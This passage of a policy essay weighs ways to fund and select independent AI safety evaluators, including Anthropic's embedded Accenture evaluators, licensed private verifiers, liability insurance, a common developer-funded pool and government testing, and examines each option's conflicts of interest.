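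Anthropic has gone further than its own proposal by paying Accenture to place evaluators inside the company. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each firm is expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years, far more than the public tenders offer, and the evaluators will have access similar to an employee's. But *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture has other customers and could withstand losing one, which gives it some independence, but an investment of that size gives it a strong reason to keep the relationship.

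Under another proposal, the state would license private verification organisations, which would compete to certify developers. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traces the idea to Gillian Hadfield's work on "regulatory markets" and Dean Ball's on "private governance". Supporters argue that legislators understand AI less well than the companies do, and that fixed rules can't keep up with it. They also argue that private verifiers are closer to the technology, and that competition gives them a reason to improve their methods.

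The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require the largest developers to retain licensed verifiers. Connecticut has created a pilot scheme with up to five of them. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that California's governor signed one law in September 2026 on standards for verification organisations and another creating a registry of evaluators. (AI Frontiers counts the first of these, SB 813, as having failed.)

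AI Frontiers objects that developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers, so verifiers would compete to please them. The Gujarat experiment supports this objection, because many of its auditors filed false reports even though they were certified, faced limits on repeat work and could lose their licences. A licensing scheme could avoid the problem by having the state assign verifiers. Pollution audits in one Indian state are only a rough guide to AI, as Duflo and colleagues' caution about other sectors implies, but no comparable experiment with AI evaluators has contradicted their findings.

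AI Frontiers would instead require developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer loses its own money if it underestimates a risk, so it has a reason to buy scored forecasts, and it can calculate much of its value curve from the claims it expects to pay. But an insurer whose policy pays at most $50 million gains nothing from learning whether an accident would cost $1 billion or $10 billion. Insurers may also have no interest in forecasts of harms that no court can trace to a particular developer, because those harms wouldn't lead to successful claims.

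Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose a common fund that would choose and pay the evaluators. Developers might contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million for a leading company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, and evaluators would rotate between companies. Even $10 million would pay for about 71 tests like B's. (Tlaie was a fellow at SaferAI, the sort of organisation that the fund might support.)

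A fund like this would break the direct financial link between an evaluator and the company it evaluates, as the central pool did in Gujarat, but it wouldn't remove the industry's common interest in reassuring forecasts. If contributions are voluntary, developers that dislike the results can stop paying. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum could start the fund. The independence of the fund's managers would then be especially important, because the Forum's members are AI developers. A compulsory levy would be safer, but it requires legislation.

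Governments can also hire evaluators or do the testing themselves. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a combination in November 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists testing and auditing among five principles for legislation. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that, under the proposal, government agencies or outside organisations they license would test every frontier model for risks in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other areas of national security. If a model posed an unacceptable risk to the public, the government could block its release, or its training and use inside the company. Evaluators would also work inside every frontier company.

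Amodei argues for compulsion on the grounds that a single company that defects could endanger the public even if all the others behave safely. His proposal is more demanding than Anthropic's earlier one, since developers would have to use an evaluator that an agency had approved. But a licence alone doesn't settle who picks the tester for a particular model or who pays. If the developer does both, the conflict of interest remains. The power to block a model also gives the developer a stronger incentive to seek a favourable report, because spending a few hundred thousand dollars on one could avoid a delay worth millions.

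Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes an unenthusiastic response to the plan outside Anthropic. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto any such law. Some states may act sooner. The Massachusetts Senate has passed a bill requiring independent evaluators to test the most capable models for catastrophic risk. But Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, notes that the House version has no such provision and that the bill will expire if the two chambers don't agree by 5 January.

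Government funding doesn't guarantee neutrality or competence. According to the Future of Life Institute, Kai Zenner, a digital policy adviser at the European Parliament, told a conference that most EU member states are "almost broke" and are losing experts to technology companies. Zenner also warned that countries may hesitate to enforce the rules against AI companies they are investing in. A levy on developers would help with the shortage of money and experts. To reduce the conflict of interest, governments could separate the agency that buys the forecasts from the one that promotes the industry, and require the buyer to publish every forecast and its eventual score.
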